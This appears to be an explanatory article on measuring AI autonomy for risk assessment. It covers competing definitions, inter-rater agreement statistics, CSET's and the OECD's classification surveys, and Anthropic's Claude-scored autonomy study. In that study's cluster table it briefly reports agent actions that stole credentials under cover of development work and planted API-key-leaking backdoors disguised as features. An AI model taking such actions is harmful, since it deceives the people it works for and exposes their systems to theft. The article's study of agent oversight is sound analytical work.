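# Replacing subjective autonomy ratings with classification criteria in AI risk assessment

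## Autonomy ratings and how agreement between assessors is measured

An autonomy rating is an assessor's judgment of how far an AI system decides and acts without a person's direction or approval, given as a level on an ordered scale. Developers, auditors and researchers make these ratings as part of risk assessment, which means judging what harm a system could do and what precautions it needs. Many of the scales are informal. Their levels have names (low, medium, high) or numbers (1 to 10) but no written test for deciding between them, so two assessors can easily give the same system different ratings. The proposed remedy is classification criteria, which are written rules for what an assessor must observe before placing a system at a given level. Judging whether the criteria work requires a way to measure how far assessors agree and a clear definition of autonomy, which is contested.

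### Why assessors rate autonomy

Autonomy matters for risk because it affects how much a system can do before a person steps in. Suppose an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or a command line, is about to delete the wrong database. If it has to show each command to an engineer first, an engineer who reads the command can stop the mistake in a few seconds. If it runs alone overnight, the database is gone by morning, and the agent may have spent hours building on the error. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents pose heightened risks because they act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) adds that longer runs make this worse. When no one checks each step,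 errors compound as the run continues.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people rise as users cede more control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, want to use levels of autonomy to decide where and when an agent needs which kind of oversight. An agent that executes a predefined workflow may need little, while one that acts independently may need rigorous safety verification and monitoring. They argue that without gradations, regulators would apply one standard to both, and would either burden the first unnecessarily or regulate the second too lightly to be safe. But if ratings determine safeguards and two assessors rate the same agent differently, the agent's safeguards will depend on who assessed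 it.

A low autonomy rating does not mean a system is safe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list autonomy as one of several factors, along with capability, access to outside systems and the quality of institutional safeguards, and point out that people can do severe harm through systems with little autonomy. A chatbot that takes no actions can still give dangerous instructions to someone who will follow them.

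### Autonomy and capability

Capability is what a system can do when asked, whether or not anyone allows it to do so unsupervised. Autonomy is the degree to which the system decides and acts without human direction or approval in a given deployment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that performs well on benchmarks but must consult its user before taking each action, so it has high capability but low autonomy. Deleting the line of configuration that requires this consultation would sharply increase the agent's autonomy without changing the model.

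The reverse case is just as ordinary. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator and which runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums unsupervised. A thermostat, which is simpler still, operates independently but cannot reason about goals. The trade publication PPC Land reports the thermostat example from the OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*.

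Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about capability. They grant that capability may influence autonomy, and in practice the influence is presumably strong, because few companies will leave an agent unsupervised overnight if it goes astray within ten minutes. This correlation helps explain why people still confuse the two. An assessor who mistakes capability for autonomy will often come close to the right level, but will be badly wrong about a capable system under close human control or a crude system under none.

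### Two families of definition

Not everyone uses "autonomy" in the sense just given. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, sorts existing definitions into two families. The first defines autonomy as the absence of human oversight. As an example, the catalogue cites the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, under which an autonomous system can modify its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight". Read literally, this definition is so demanding that an agent could work unsupervised for a week on a goal set by its user and still not meet it. The second family defines autonomy as the ability to act in a complex environment and adapt to it, which for today's agents mostly means the ability to complete long tasks unaided.

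Gipiškis and colleagues' own definition borrows from both. They call a system autonomous if it can carry out many steps in a row, in a complicated setting, "without necessary human supervision or correction". Because of the word "necessary", the definition depends on how much supervision a system needs rather than how much it gets, so it belongs with the definitions based on ability. They therefore use two scales. One has six levels of autonomy, treated as a capability, from deterministic systems to systems that can modify or replicate themselves. The other has six degrees of supervision, taken from the ISO standard, from full control by an operator to a system that performs its entire mission without external intervention. Keeping the scales apart is sensible, but the terminology conflicts with that of Feng and colleagues, who make a similar separation and use "autonomy" for supervision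 rather than capability.

Published autonomy scales grade systems on different things. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks for agents, compares four of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted their scale from the levels for driving automation, grade a system by how much it can do alone, from a single automated task to every task. Morris and colleagues, in a scale proposed in 2023, grade it by the role of the AI, from tool to independent agent, while Feng and colleagues use the role of the user. The OECD grades a system only by what has to happen before it acts. At the lowest level, the system makes recommendations and a person decides whether to act on them. At the second, the system acts only once a person has approved; at the third, it acts unless a person stops it; and at the fourth, it acts with no human involvement.

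Two imaginary systems show how differently these scales can rate the same system. The first is a programming agent that can complete work that would take a skilled engineer a full day, but the company using it requires approval before every command. The second can only pay incoming invoices, which it does automatically and unsupervised.

| System | OECD's scale (4 levels) | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale (5 levels) |
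|---|---|---|
| Programming agent that waits for approval | Level 2 | Level 3 or higher, going by what it can do |
| Invoice payer that nobody watches | Level 4 | Level 1 |

The order of the two systems reverses. More careful scoring would not help, because each placement is a reasonable interpretation of its scale. If a report gives only "autonomy: high", the reader cannot tell which of the two systems it describes.

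Mixing the families is common. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance, but find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act. It found that the legal definitions consistently conflate what a model can do with how developers have built the agent around it, and treat autonomy as a single quantity.

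The same mistake is easy to make with the "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Time horizons express the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete as the time that human experts need for them. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. This does not mean that the model can work independently for four hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects that reading with a plain "No". METR (2026) lists the same correction first in a note on the measure's limitations. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* plots agents on separate axes for autonomy, which is the share of decisions an agent takes without a person, and horizon, which is the length of the run it must sustain to reach its goal.

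From here on, autonomy means how far a deployed system acts without human direction or approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a highly autonomous agent as one that decides and executes on its own, and a less autonomous agent as one that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints.

### Four sources of disagreement

A shared definition removes one reason for assessors to differ, and there are at least three more.

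1. Assessors mean different things by autonomy. One rates the programming agent above as high because it can do a day's work, and another rates it as low because it waits for approval.
2. They draw the lines between levels in different places. Both know that an agent asks permission only before spending money; one calls that "medium" and the other "high".
3. They rate different units. One rates the model, another the product with its default settings, and a third the configuration in which a customer has switched the approvals off.
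4. They use different evidence. One reads the developer's documentation, which describes a confirmation step before each purchase, while another reads the activity logs and finds that users routinely bypass it.

Writing down the autonomy levels does not guarantee that assessors will agree. Of the six levels in Gipiškis and colleagues, the only one for opaque systems requires the system to be deterministic, and every level for indeterministic systems requires transparency. A typical large language model is opaque and usually gives varying answers to the same input, so it fits none of the six. Two conscientious assessors would each have to decide which requirement to ignore.

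On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, a model can't be rated for autonomy until someone specifies the deployment. They describe the same agent at every level, keeping its model, tools, environment and task constant and changing only how it involves its user. The unit of assessment is easy to overlook because people tend to refer to a system by its product name.

Assessors can also give the same rating for different reasons. Two may both write "medium", one because the agent is mediocre at long tasks and the other because it asks permission half the time. Despite the matching ratings, they would disagree about what to do next.

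### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, which is the share of assessor pairs that chose the same level for a system, averaged over all systems. Three assessors make three pairs, so a system scores 1 if all three choose the same level, 1/3 if only two do, and 0 if each chooses a different level.

Raw agreement flatters assessors, since people who guess will sometimes match. Kappa statistics correct for this. Cohen's kappa handles two assessors, and Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, handles any fixed number. Suppose $n$ assessors each rate $N$ systems, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of assessors who put system $i$ at level $j$. Then

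$$\bar P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the raw agreement and $p_j$ is the share of all ratings that went to level $j$. The sum of the squared shares, $\bar P_e$, is the agreement expected if assessors picked levels at random in those proportions. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance, and negative for agreement below that level.

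Suppose three assessors rate ten systems as low, middle or high, with these results:

| Number of systems | Votes for high | Votes for middle | Votes for low | Agreement on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Raw agreement is (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. Of the thirty ratings, 24 are high, 3 are middle and 3 are low, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.41.

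Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80 because most of the ratings are at one level. When four ratings in five are "high", assessors choosing at random in those proportions would agree about two times in three, which leaves only 0.34 for agreement beyond chance. Disagreement on the three split systems removes more than half of that. If the same assessors had rated a more varied set, with three systems unanimously high, three unanimously low, one unanimously middle and three split two to one between middle and a neighbouring level, raw agreement would still be 0.80 but kappa would be about 0.70. If instead the one low system in the table had been unanimously high, raw agreement would again be 0.80 but kappa would fall to about −0.11.

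Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, in which three raters scored indicators of animal welfare, reports some cases of this. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives two possible causes, which are that most of the subjects really do belong in one category or that at least one rater favours it. In autonomy ratings, ten similar agent products will fall mostly into one level however good the criteria are, but better criteria might correct an assessor who rates every agent "high". Kappa alone does not distinguish these cases, so a study ought to publish its raw agreement and the spread of its ratings as well. *Measuring agreement among several raters* also recommends checking what each category contributes to the total.

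Fleiss' kappa in this form ignores the order of the levels, so a split between low and high counts no more heavily than one between middle and high. Weighted versions penalise distant disagreements more, and the choice of weights can change how strong the agreement appears. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI models on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on two. Cohen's kappa for those ratings is 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic ones. On the customary labels, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, the unweighted figure is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and both weighted figures are "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). These labels rest on Landis and Koch's opinion. *Beyond Training* specified quadratic weights before anyone compared the ratings, so the weights could not be picked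 afterwards to give the highest figure. It also reports the raw agreement, and notes that with only seven items, changing a single rating moves the weighted kappa by roughly 0.13.

### Agreement and validity

Even a kappa of 1 would not show that a rating is valid, meaning that it measures the property that matters for risk. A rule that rated a system "high" whenever its product page contained the word "autonomous" would produce almost perfect agreement but be of almost no use to a risk assessor. More realistically, assessors who all rate autonomy from the same capability benchmark will agree, but they will give an agent the same rating whether or not it must ask before every action. Time horizons raise a similar question. Anyone with the same data and model can recompute them, but *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) calls for careful assessment of their validity outside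 software engineering, and suggests that human working time may not be the best measure of a task there. Poor agreement limits validity, because if three assessors put one deployment at three different levels, at least two of them are wrong, but all three can also choose the same wrong level.

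## An experiment in which 361 people classified the same AI systems

In late 2020, Catherine Aiken of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group, ran a survey experiment to find out how consistently people classify AI systems when given the same definitions and descriptions. Aiken published the results in *Classifying AI Systems* (November 2021). The systems include an iceberg detector, a credit scorer and a program that plays Go, and none of them resembles a present-day agent. Everyone who rated a system read the same short text about it, so differences in evidence could not explain their disagreements, which came mostly from how people understood the levels and where they drew the lines between them.

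CSET developed the classification frameworks with the US Department of Homeland Security and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Both wanted to use the frameworks. The department needed a way to sort AI systems for its AI strategy, and the OECD was drafting a framework for policymakers.

### The scales and the threshold for consistency

Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one framework, then read descriptions of three to five systems and chose a level for each attribute in the framework. Together they made 1,831 classifications. The first 182 people took part in September 2020 and all used the same framework. In December, CSET randomly assigned another 179 people to use one of three other frameworks.

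| Scale | Autonomy levels | Also rated | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-to-none | high, medium, low, none | impact | 15 |
| Significant-to-minimal | significant, some, minimal | impact | 8 |
| Action-to-perception | action, decision, perception | impact | 8 |
| OECD draft | high, medium, low | eight other attributes | 7 |

Impact means the harm a system's decisions could cause, from "little to no effect" to death or a grave risk to national security. Impact is a useful comparison because the same people rated it from the same descriptions.

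Aiken called a classification consistent if at least 65% of people chose the same level, and accurate if that level also matched the one chosen by experts. The 65% threshold leaves room for sampling error, so a level that reaches it very probably has a true majority. But it is a lenient standard of agreement. If 65% of people choose one of three levels, two people picked at random will agree only 48% to 55% of the time, depending on how the other 35% split.

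### Using the action-to-perception scale

A system has action autonomy if, in normal operation, it "executes an action without human involvement". It has decision autonomy if it produces a prediction or recommendation but "requires a human to take output-directed action". It has perception autonomy if it "flags information that requires human evaluation, decision, and action".

The credit scorer is fairly easy to classify. It combines a loan applicant's payment history with a set of rules to compute a score, then recommends granting or denying the loan. A person reviews both the score and the recommendation before deciding. The system does not lend money, which rules out action autonomy. It has decision autonomy because it recommends an outcome rather than flagging something for a person to evaluate.

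The iceberg detector, C-CORE, is harder to classify. It scans satellite images, works out the type, size and position of objects in the ocean, and enters them in a marine safety database that officials use to evaluate shipping routes. Nobody approves the entries, and the scale counts actions that influence "physical or virtual environments", so an assessor could reasonably choose the action level. Another assessor might think the relevant action is rerouting a ship, which people decide, and choose a lower level.

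The distinction between decision and perception autonomy is also slight. The questionnaire for CSET's *Classifying AI Systems* gives respondents worked examples of each. In the decision example, a program scans network traffic for malware and sends administrators a report with its predictions. In the perception example, a program scans a dataset for personal information and sends an operator a report that flags what it finds. Both programs detect something, report it and leave the next step to a person. The difference is whether the output is described as a prediction or a flag, which has little to do with how much the system does without human direction.

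### Results

With the action-to-perception scale, people agreed on the experts' autonomy level for two of the eight systems. No other autonomy scale did better. When classifying impact, the same people reached the agreement threshold for five of the eight.

Individual scores show the same gap. On average, a person using the action-to-perception scale matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings but only 48% of autonomy ratings. Someone guessing at random among three levels would match them about a third of the time.

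Aiken also calculated raw agreement between pairs of respondents for the three scales that covered only autonomy and impact. It ranged from 94% for the impact of the Aegis missile defence system to 28% for the autonomy of two systems on the high-to-none scale. One of these helps aircraft crews spot people in the water, and the other scores the quality of face images. If ratings were spread evenly across the scale's four levels, agreement would be 25%, barely less than the 28% observed. Aiken did not calculate kappa, so the published figures do not show how much of the agreement on other systems was due to chance.

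Where people did agree on autonomy, the system tended to be at the top of the scale. This fits the definitions, because a description can easily make clear whether a system fires an interceptor or makes a move in a game by itself, whereas the lower levels depend on distinctions like that between a prediction and a flag.

People who used the OECD draft agreed on the autonomy of only one system, Caster, which predicts harmful interactions between drugs and whose output scientists evaluate. Of the people who rated it, 76% chose medium, while the experts had chosen low. In the questionnaire, medium meant that a system "provides predictions or recommendations for human action", and low meant that it "identifies information for human decision-making". Respondents read that Caster was built "to predict drug-to-drug interactions", so medium looks like the better answer.

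Aiken is also cautious about the expert ratings and treats accuracy as a weaker measure than consistency. Three to five experts usually classified each system, though some systems may have had only one, and CSET combined their answers into a single level. The experts sometimes disagreed, though Aiken does not report how often, and CSET had to settle some cases without full knowledge of the system. If experts split over Caster's autonomy, for instance, the "low" rating depended partly on how CSET resolved the split, and a respondent who chose medium may have agreed with one of the experts.

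### Whether descriptive labels help

Aiken's executive summary states that people classified autonomy better when the levels were "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were "high", "medium" and "low". The experiment gives this claim only weak support. When CSET replaced the high-to-none scale, it changed much more than the labels:

- It dropped the level for no autonomy and added a separate answer, "not an AI system".
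- It shortened the definitions.
- It added worked examples with their correct levels, and let people see a definition by hovering over a term.
- It took capability out of the definition of autonomy.

The change to the definition may matter most. On the high-to-none scale, a highly autonomous system has the "capability for self-governance", can adapt to uncertainty and carries out its decisions without a person. But the programming agent from the previous section, which can do a day's work but needs approval for every command, would rate high for its ability to adapt and medium for its need for approval. The later scales classify a system only by what it does without human involvement, which removes that conflict.

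The two groups also took part three months apart and rated different sets of systems, so people were not randomly assigned to the old scale or the new ones.

The significant-to-minimal and action-to-perception scales allow a cleaner comparison, because CSET randomly assigned people to them in the same wave and they have almost identical definitions, examples and rubrics but different names for the autonomy levels. If descriptive names helped, the action-to-perception scale should have produced clearly better results on autonomy, but it did not. Aiken reports only slight variation in consistency on autonomy, mostly between the high-to-none scale and the two later ones, and in the body of the report attributes it to the shorter definitions and the removal of "no autonomy". Individual respondents' average accuracy was also similar on the two later scales.

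The action-to-perception scale produced more consistent classifications overall. But Aiken attributes this mainly to the impact ratings, whose levels had the same names on both scales. Clearer autonomy labels may have let people give more attention to impact. Chance seems at least as likely an explanation, since with eight systems per scale, one system crossing the 65% line changes the result by 12.5 percentage points.

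An appendix repeats the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a classification as consistent if more than 50% of people agree. The share of systems with a consistent autonomy level then more than doubles on both later scales, and their lead over the high-to-none scale grows. Many systems evidently had a majority for one level that fell short of 65%. This result strengthens the case that something in the redesign helped, but it does not show that the labels were responsible.

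The OECD draft offers some evidence on the other side. It had short definitions and the conventional labels, and no system classified with it received a consistent and accurate autonomy level. However, its users also had to rate eight other attributes, and their worked examples came without answers. The OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a later summary of the experiment, weakens the claim about labels to "some evidence", which is closer to what the data support.

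Descriptive labels may still help people who read a rating, though the experiment did not test this. "Action autonomy" gives a reader a much better idea of what the system does than "significant autonomy".

### The effect of a summary rubric

The evidence for a rubric is stronger, because CSET randomly assigned who received one and kept the framework the same. About half of the first group could consult a grid beside the question. It briefly described each combination of autonomy level and impact level, such as a system that makes a recommendation for a person to carry out, where the decision could lead to death. The others had read the same definitions but had no grid.

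People without the rubric matched the experts on 43% of their ratings, and people with it did significantly better. The comparison used a one-tailed test, which tested only for an improvement and was easier to pass than the usual two-tailed test. Each person gave ten ratings, so the 1,820 ratings in the comparison carry less information than single ratings from 1,820 people would.

The result combines autonomy with impact. The rubric plainly did not solve the problem with autonomy, since the 28% pairwise agreement came from people who had the rubric. Of the eight systems that appeared only in the first wave, five received a consistent and accurate impact level with the rubric, but Aiken lists none that received a consistent and accurate autonomy level.

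### Crowd workers and thin descriptions

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers, not risk assessors. They spent an average of just under 11 minutes on the survey, including reading the framework, and only 13% reported high familiarity with AI. They do seem to have paid attention. In the second wave, 94% passed a check question, and many left detailed comments. Of the 180 comments CSET analysed, 66 contained criticism. The most common criticism was that the definitions were unclear, followed by the need for more examples.

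The experiment found little sign that knowing more about AI helped. People who called themselves familiar with AI were no more accurate than the rest. CSET also recruited 11 US government staff, who matched the experts on 58% of ratings, against 52% for the crowd workers. The staff were consistent on 57% of impact classifications and 29% of autonomy classifications. These figures are weak evidence because they come from four to six people per system and pool three scales, but they again show a gap between impact and autonomy. Neither group had any training beyond the instructions, so the results provide little evidence about people who have practised with a scale and discussed the hard cases.

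Respondents were also handicapped by the short descriptions they worked from. CSET wrote a paragraph about each system from public information, trying to include enough for a classification without giving away the wording of the right answer. The paragraph on the face-image scorer only implied where people used it, and respondents assigned it to a range of industries. Classifying autonomy depends on who acts on the output and whether anyone can stop the system first, and a general product description can easily omit these facts. An assessor who can question the developer or watch the system run should do better. However, assessors in practice choose their own evidence, so they may also disagree because they read different documents, which Aiken's respondents could not do.

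*OECD Classification Framework* (OECD, 2021), a January 2021 memo, covers the first 38 people to finish with the OECD draft. Of the people who read a framework's instructions but completed no classifications, 76% had been given that draft. Those who stayed may well have found it easier to understand than those who quit, in which case the final results overstate how consistently a typical reader would use it.

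The same memo lists autonomy among the attributes that people classified well, because a majority had chosen the right level for all but two systems. In the full results, no system met the 65% threshold at the right level. The difference is partly due to the higher threshold, and may also be partly due to the small sample, since 38 people rating three systems each gives only about 16 ratings per system.

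The memo's reviewers were still unsure how to tell "where the system starts and ends", a problem that better definitions of the levels would not fix. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a dispute that was partly about such a boundary, in which the facial recognition company Clearview AI told regulators that its algorithm was separate from its database. In an autonomy rating, the boundary determines whether a person who checks the output counts as part of the system or as a user.

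### The OECD framework and its own survey

The OECD (2022) published the finished *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* in February 2022. More than 60 experts took part in the working group. The framework describes a system under five headings, including the people it affects and the tasks it performs. The OECD intended it for uses such as public registers of algorithms, incident reports and risk assessment.

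The framework's four autonomy levels come from a typology that originated in aviation, and the OECD still used them in 2026. The levels are no-, low-, medium- and high-action autonomy, ranging from a system that only makes recommendations to one that acts with no human involvement.

These levels differ from the ones Aiken tested, although some of the names are the same. A system that only makes recommendations for a person to act on had medium autonomy in the version Aiken tested, but has none under the published wording. Anyone who reads "medium autonomy" in an assessment based on the OECD framework therefore needs to know which version the assessor used. The published wording is better for risk assessment because each level depends on what a person must or can do before the system acts.

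The new wording was already in the OECD's (2021) consultation draft, released the year before. In the draft, the OECD marked autonomy as a core criterion and asked the public whether AI systems could be "classified consistently & reliably" with the core criteria. People could try classifying a system in an accompanying survey, which received more than 850 responses. About 700 were incomplete, and 151 people finished classifying one of seven example systems.

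The average consistency for autonomy was 56%. The OECD bases consistency on the share of people who give the same answer. Of the 24 criteria for which it published a figure, only the quality of the data scored lower, at 52%, and how the model was built tied with autonomy. A separate question about the degree of human involvement scored only slightly higher, at 58%. The results varied widely by system.

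| System | People | Consistency on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program | 28 | High (over 65%) |
| Voice assistant | 17 | Medium (over 50%) |
| Face-image scorer | 12 | Medium (over 50%) |
| Caster | 10 | Medium (over 50%) |
| Online shopping recommendations | 51 | Low |
| Credit scorer | 26 | Low |
| C-CORE | 7 | Low |

AlphaGo Zero is again easy to classify because it makes its own moves. Fifty-one people rated the shopping system, and no level received a clear majority. The system suggests products that the shopper can ignore, which sounds like no autonomy. But it also decides what to display to each shopper without anyone at the company approving the choice, which sounds like high autonomy. The answer depends on whether "the human" in the definitions is the customer or the operator, which is not specified. The framework's short description of the credit scorer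 omits who grants the loan.

The survey may not have tested the published autonomy scale. The OECD's table of results lists three possible answers for autonomy, while the draft and the final framework have four levels. Nobody seems to have measured agreement on the four-level version before publication.

The framework's own examples suggest that the four levels are not easy to apply. The working group rated GPT-3, an early large language model, as having low autonomy when used for creative writing. Low autonomy means that the system acts once a person agrees. But a writer who keeps or discards a draft is using the output at will, which is the definition of no autonomy. The group rated a factory management system as having medium autonomy, which requires that a person can veto its actions. The system's description mentions dashboards, schedules, and people who are "often involved" in what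 follows, but no veto.

After the survey, the OECD added a caveat to some criteria on which respondents' answers were inconsistent, warning that users might not find objective and consistent information about them. It added the caveat to a system's potential to displace workers (64% consistency) and its technical maturity (68%), but not to its autonomy (56%).

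## Anthropic's 1-to-10 autonomy scores for agent actions

The people in Aiken's and the OECD's surveys rated systems from a short description. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had much better evidence for its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), because it holds records of what agents do while customers use them. Claude, rather than human assessors, scored each of 998,481 agent actions from 1 to 10, once for autonomy and once for risk, and the study reports the averages. Anthropic deliberately set no rigid criteria for the levels.

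### What Claude scored

Anthropic took a random sample of tool calls from its public API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales of 1 to 10, based on the surrounding context. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 meant the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent appeared to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score meant it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the scores in each.

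| Cluster of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team credential theft disguised as development work | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Backdoors that leak API keys, disguised as ordinary features | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Automated system health checks | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Meeting reminders to participants | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Fire emergency response and safety information | 5.2 | 3.6 |
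| Bug fixes deployed to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Patient records retrieved for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Reactive chemicals moved around a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

Anthropic chose these clusters because they are extreme. Most actions on the API were low-risk, but autonomy varied more widely. Clusters scoring 3 to 4 for autonomy included making restaurant reservations and small changes to code, while those above 6 included triaging customer service requests.

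Scoring risk separately was a good decision. The health checks and the backdoors have the same autonomy score, so a safeguard triggered by autonomy alone would treat them alike. But the risk scores are also flawed, because Claude could not tell real actions from simulated ones. Anthropic suspects that many of the data thefts were security evaluations, and it does not know whether anyone executed the trades.

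The figures describe individual actions, so an agent that edits files 200 times has 200 chances to enter the sample, while one that makes a single lookup has one. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API requests into a session, so it could not rate any customer's agent as a whole. The ratings can therefore miss a day of unsupervised work made up of a hundred calls, in each of which the agent seems to be following instructions and taking a small step.

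### What a score of 7.6 means

Anthropic says it uses "autonomy" "somewhat informally" to mean the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight. It treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, so autonomy depends on the model's behaviour, how the user supervises it and the product's design. This avoids confusing autonomy with capability.

The description still combines how much an agent decides for itself with how much humans are involved. The scale runs from an agent that "executes exactly what a human explicitly requests" to one that decides what to do and how to do it, with little or no human involvement. An agent that sends meeting reminders fits neither end well. Its score should be low if the main consideration is that someone presumably told it to send reminders and it has few decisions to make, but high if it is that nobody approves each reminder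 before it is sent automatically. Claude's average of 7.6 suggests that it gave more weight to the lack of human approval. Another assessor could reasonably give more weight to how little the agent decides and score it 3.

Anthropic calls the scores "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements" and says they are more meaningful for comparing actions than for interpreting any one score. It left the levels open so that general judgment could capture considerations that nobody anticipated when designing the scale.

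That argument is fair for exploratory research. Thousands of customers build agents on the API, Anthropic sees only part of each agent, and a checklist written in advance would probably have missed some of the ways these agents work. The argument is weaker for risk assessment, where someone has to act on the score. A company that requires human approval for every agent rated 7 or above needs to know what qualifies an agent for a 7.

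### When assessors agree on the order but not the level

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben each score five agents for autonomy from 1 to 10, and their company requires extra safeguards for any agent that scores 7 or higher.

| Agent (invented) | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a server overnight | 8 | 9 |
| Answers customer emails | 6 | 8 |
| Fixes bugs and submits them for review | 5 | 7 |
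| Drafts invoices | 3 | 5 |
| Looks up stock levels | 2 | 3 |

Ana and Ben rank the agents in the same order, so the rank correlation between their scores would be 1. But they never choose the same level for an agent, so their raw agreement is 0. Ben calls things autonomous more readily than Ana does, so the company adds safeguards to three agents under his scores and one under hers. Neither has made a mistake, since the company never defined the levels.

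AI models differ in the same way as raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that grade essays and found that two models' scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Anthropic's February study largely avoids this problem because Claude did all the scoring and presumably applied much the same standard throughout.

The same difficulty arises when a newer model takes over the scoring. Anthropic notes that its method can track whether agents are moving towards more autonomous and riskier tasks, but a rise in the average score could come from a change in either the agents or the assessor. In the essay study, an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. On a 1-to-10 scale, that would be about 1.2 points, more than the 0.8-point gap between the highest and lowest of the five high-autonomy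 clusters Anthropic lists (8.3 and 7.5).

*LLM Judges as Raters* recommends having each new model version rescore a fixed set of essays so that assessors can detect and correct for shifts in scoring. Rescoring 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts in the paper's test. Averaging repeated answers from the same model made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives another reason not to take a model's consistency as proof that it is right. Across 21 models and 541,000 judgments, models that gave the same answer on a second run often had a strong position bias, meaning the order of the options influenced their choice. For every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than agreement corrected for chance.

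Ten levels may also be too many. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales on a range of tasks and found that models came closest to human scores on a 0-to-5 scale, while a 0-to-10 scale was consistently the worst. None of these three papers tested autonomy ratings, and *Reliability without Validity* found that a model's rank as a judge could change by as many as 14 places between benchmarks. The papers are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well Claude rates autonomy.

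### Averaging ordered levels

The levels of an autonomy scale are ordinal, so a 9 is more than an 8. Averaging the scores requires assuming that the step from 8 to 9 is as large as the step from 2 to 3, which nobody has established.

The spacing between levels can change which cluster of actions has the higher average score. Suppose one cluster contains three actions that all score 5, and another contains actions that score 2, 2 and 9. The averages are 5 and 4.3, so the first cluster looks more autonomous. But if the top levels are further apart than their numbers suggest, and a 9 ought to count as 15, the second cluster's average rises to 6.3 and overtakes the first, even though the order of the actions hasn't changed. Without criteria for the levels, there is no way to decide which numbering is right. Medians avoid the problem because they are 5 and 2 under either numbering.

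Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions, but the results it publishes are averages for clusters of actions, and the order of those averages can depend on how the scale is numbered. A sensible renumbering probably wouldn't reverse large differences, such as the one between the laboratory chemicals (2.9) and the health checks (8.0), but it could easily reverse small ones, such as the one between the meeting reminders (7.6) and the cryptocurrency trades (7.7).

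Averages also hide how much scores vary within a cluster. The fire-safety cluster's average of 5.2 could come from actions that nearly all scored 5, or from a mixture of lookups done on instruction and unsupervised emergency responses. A risk assessor would care mostly about the emergency responses. Anthropic acknowledges that its reassuring headline figures can obscure the riskiest and most autonomous deployments.

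*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents into risk tiers, handles this better. In its example, a hypothetical tool-using agent averages only 2.08 across the risk dimensions but scores 3 for how far it reaches into other systems and 3 for the paths by which data could leak. Those two scores put it in the high-risk tier regardless of its average.

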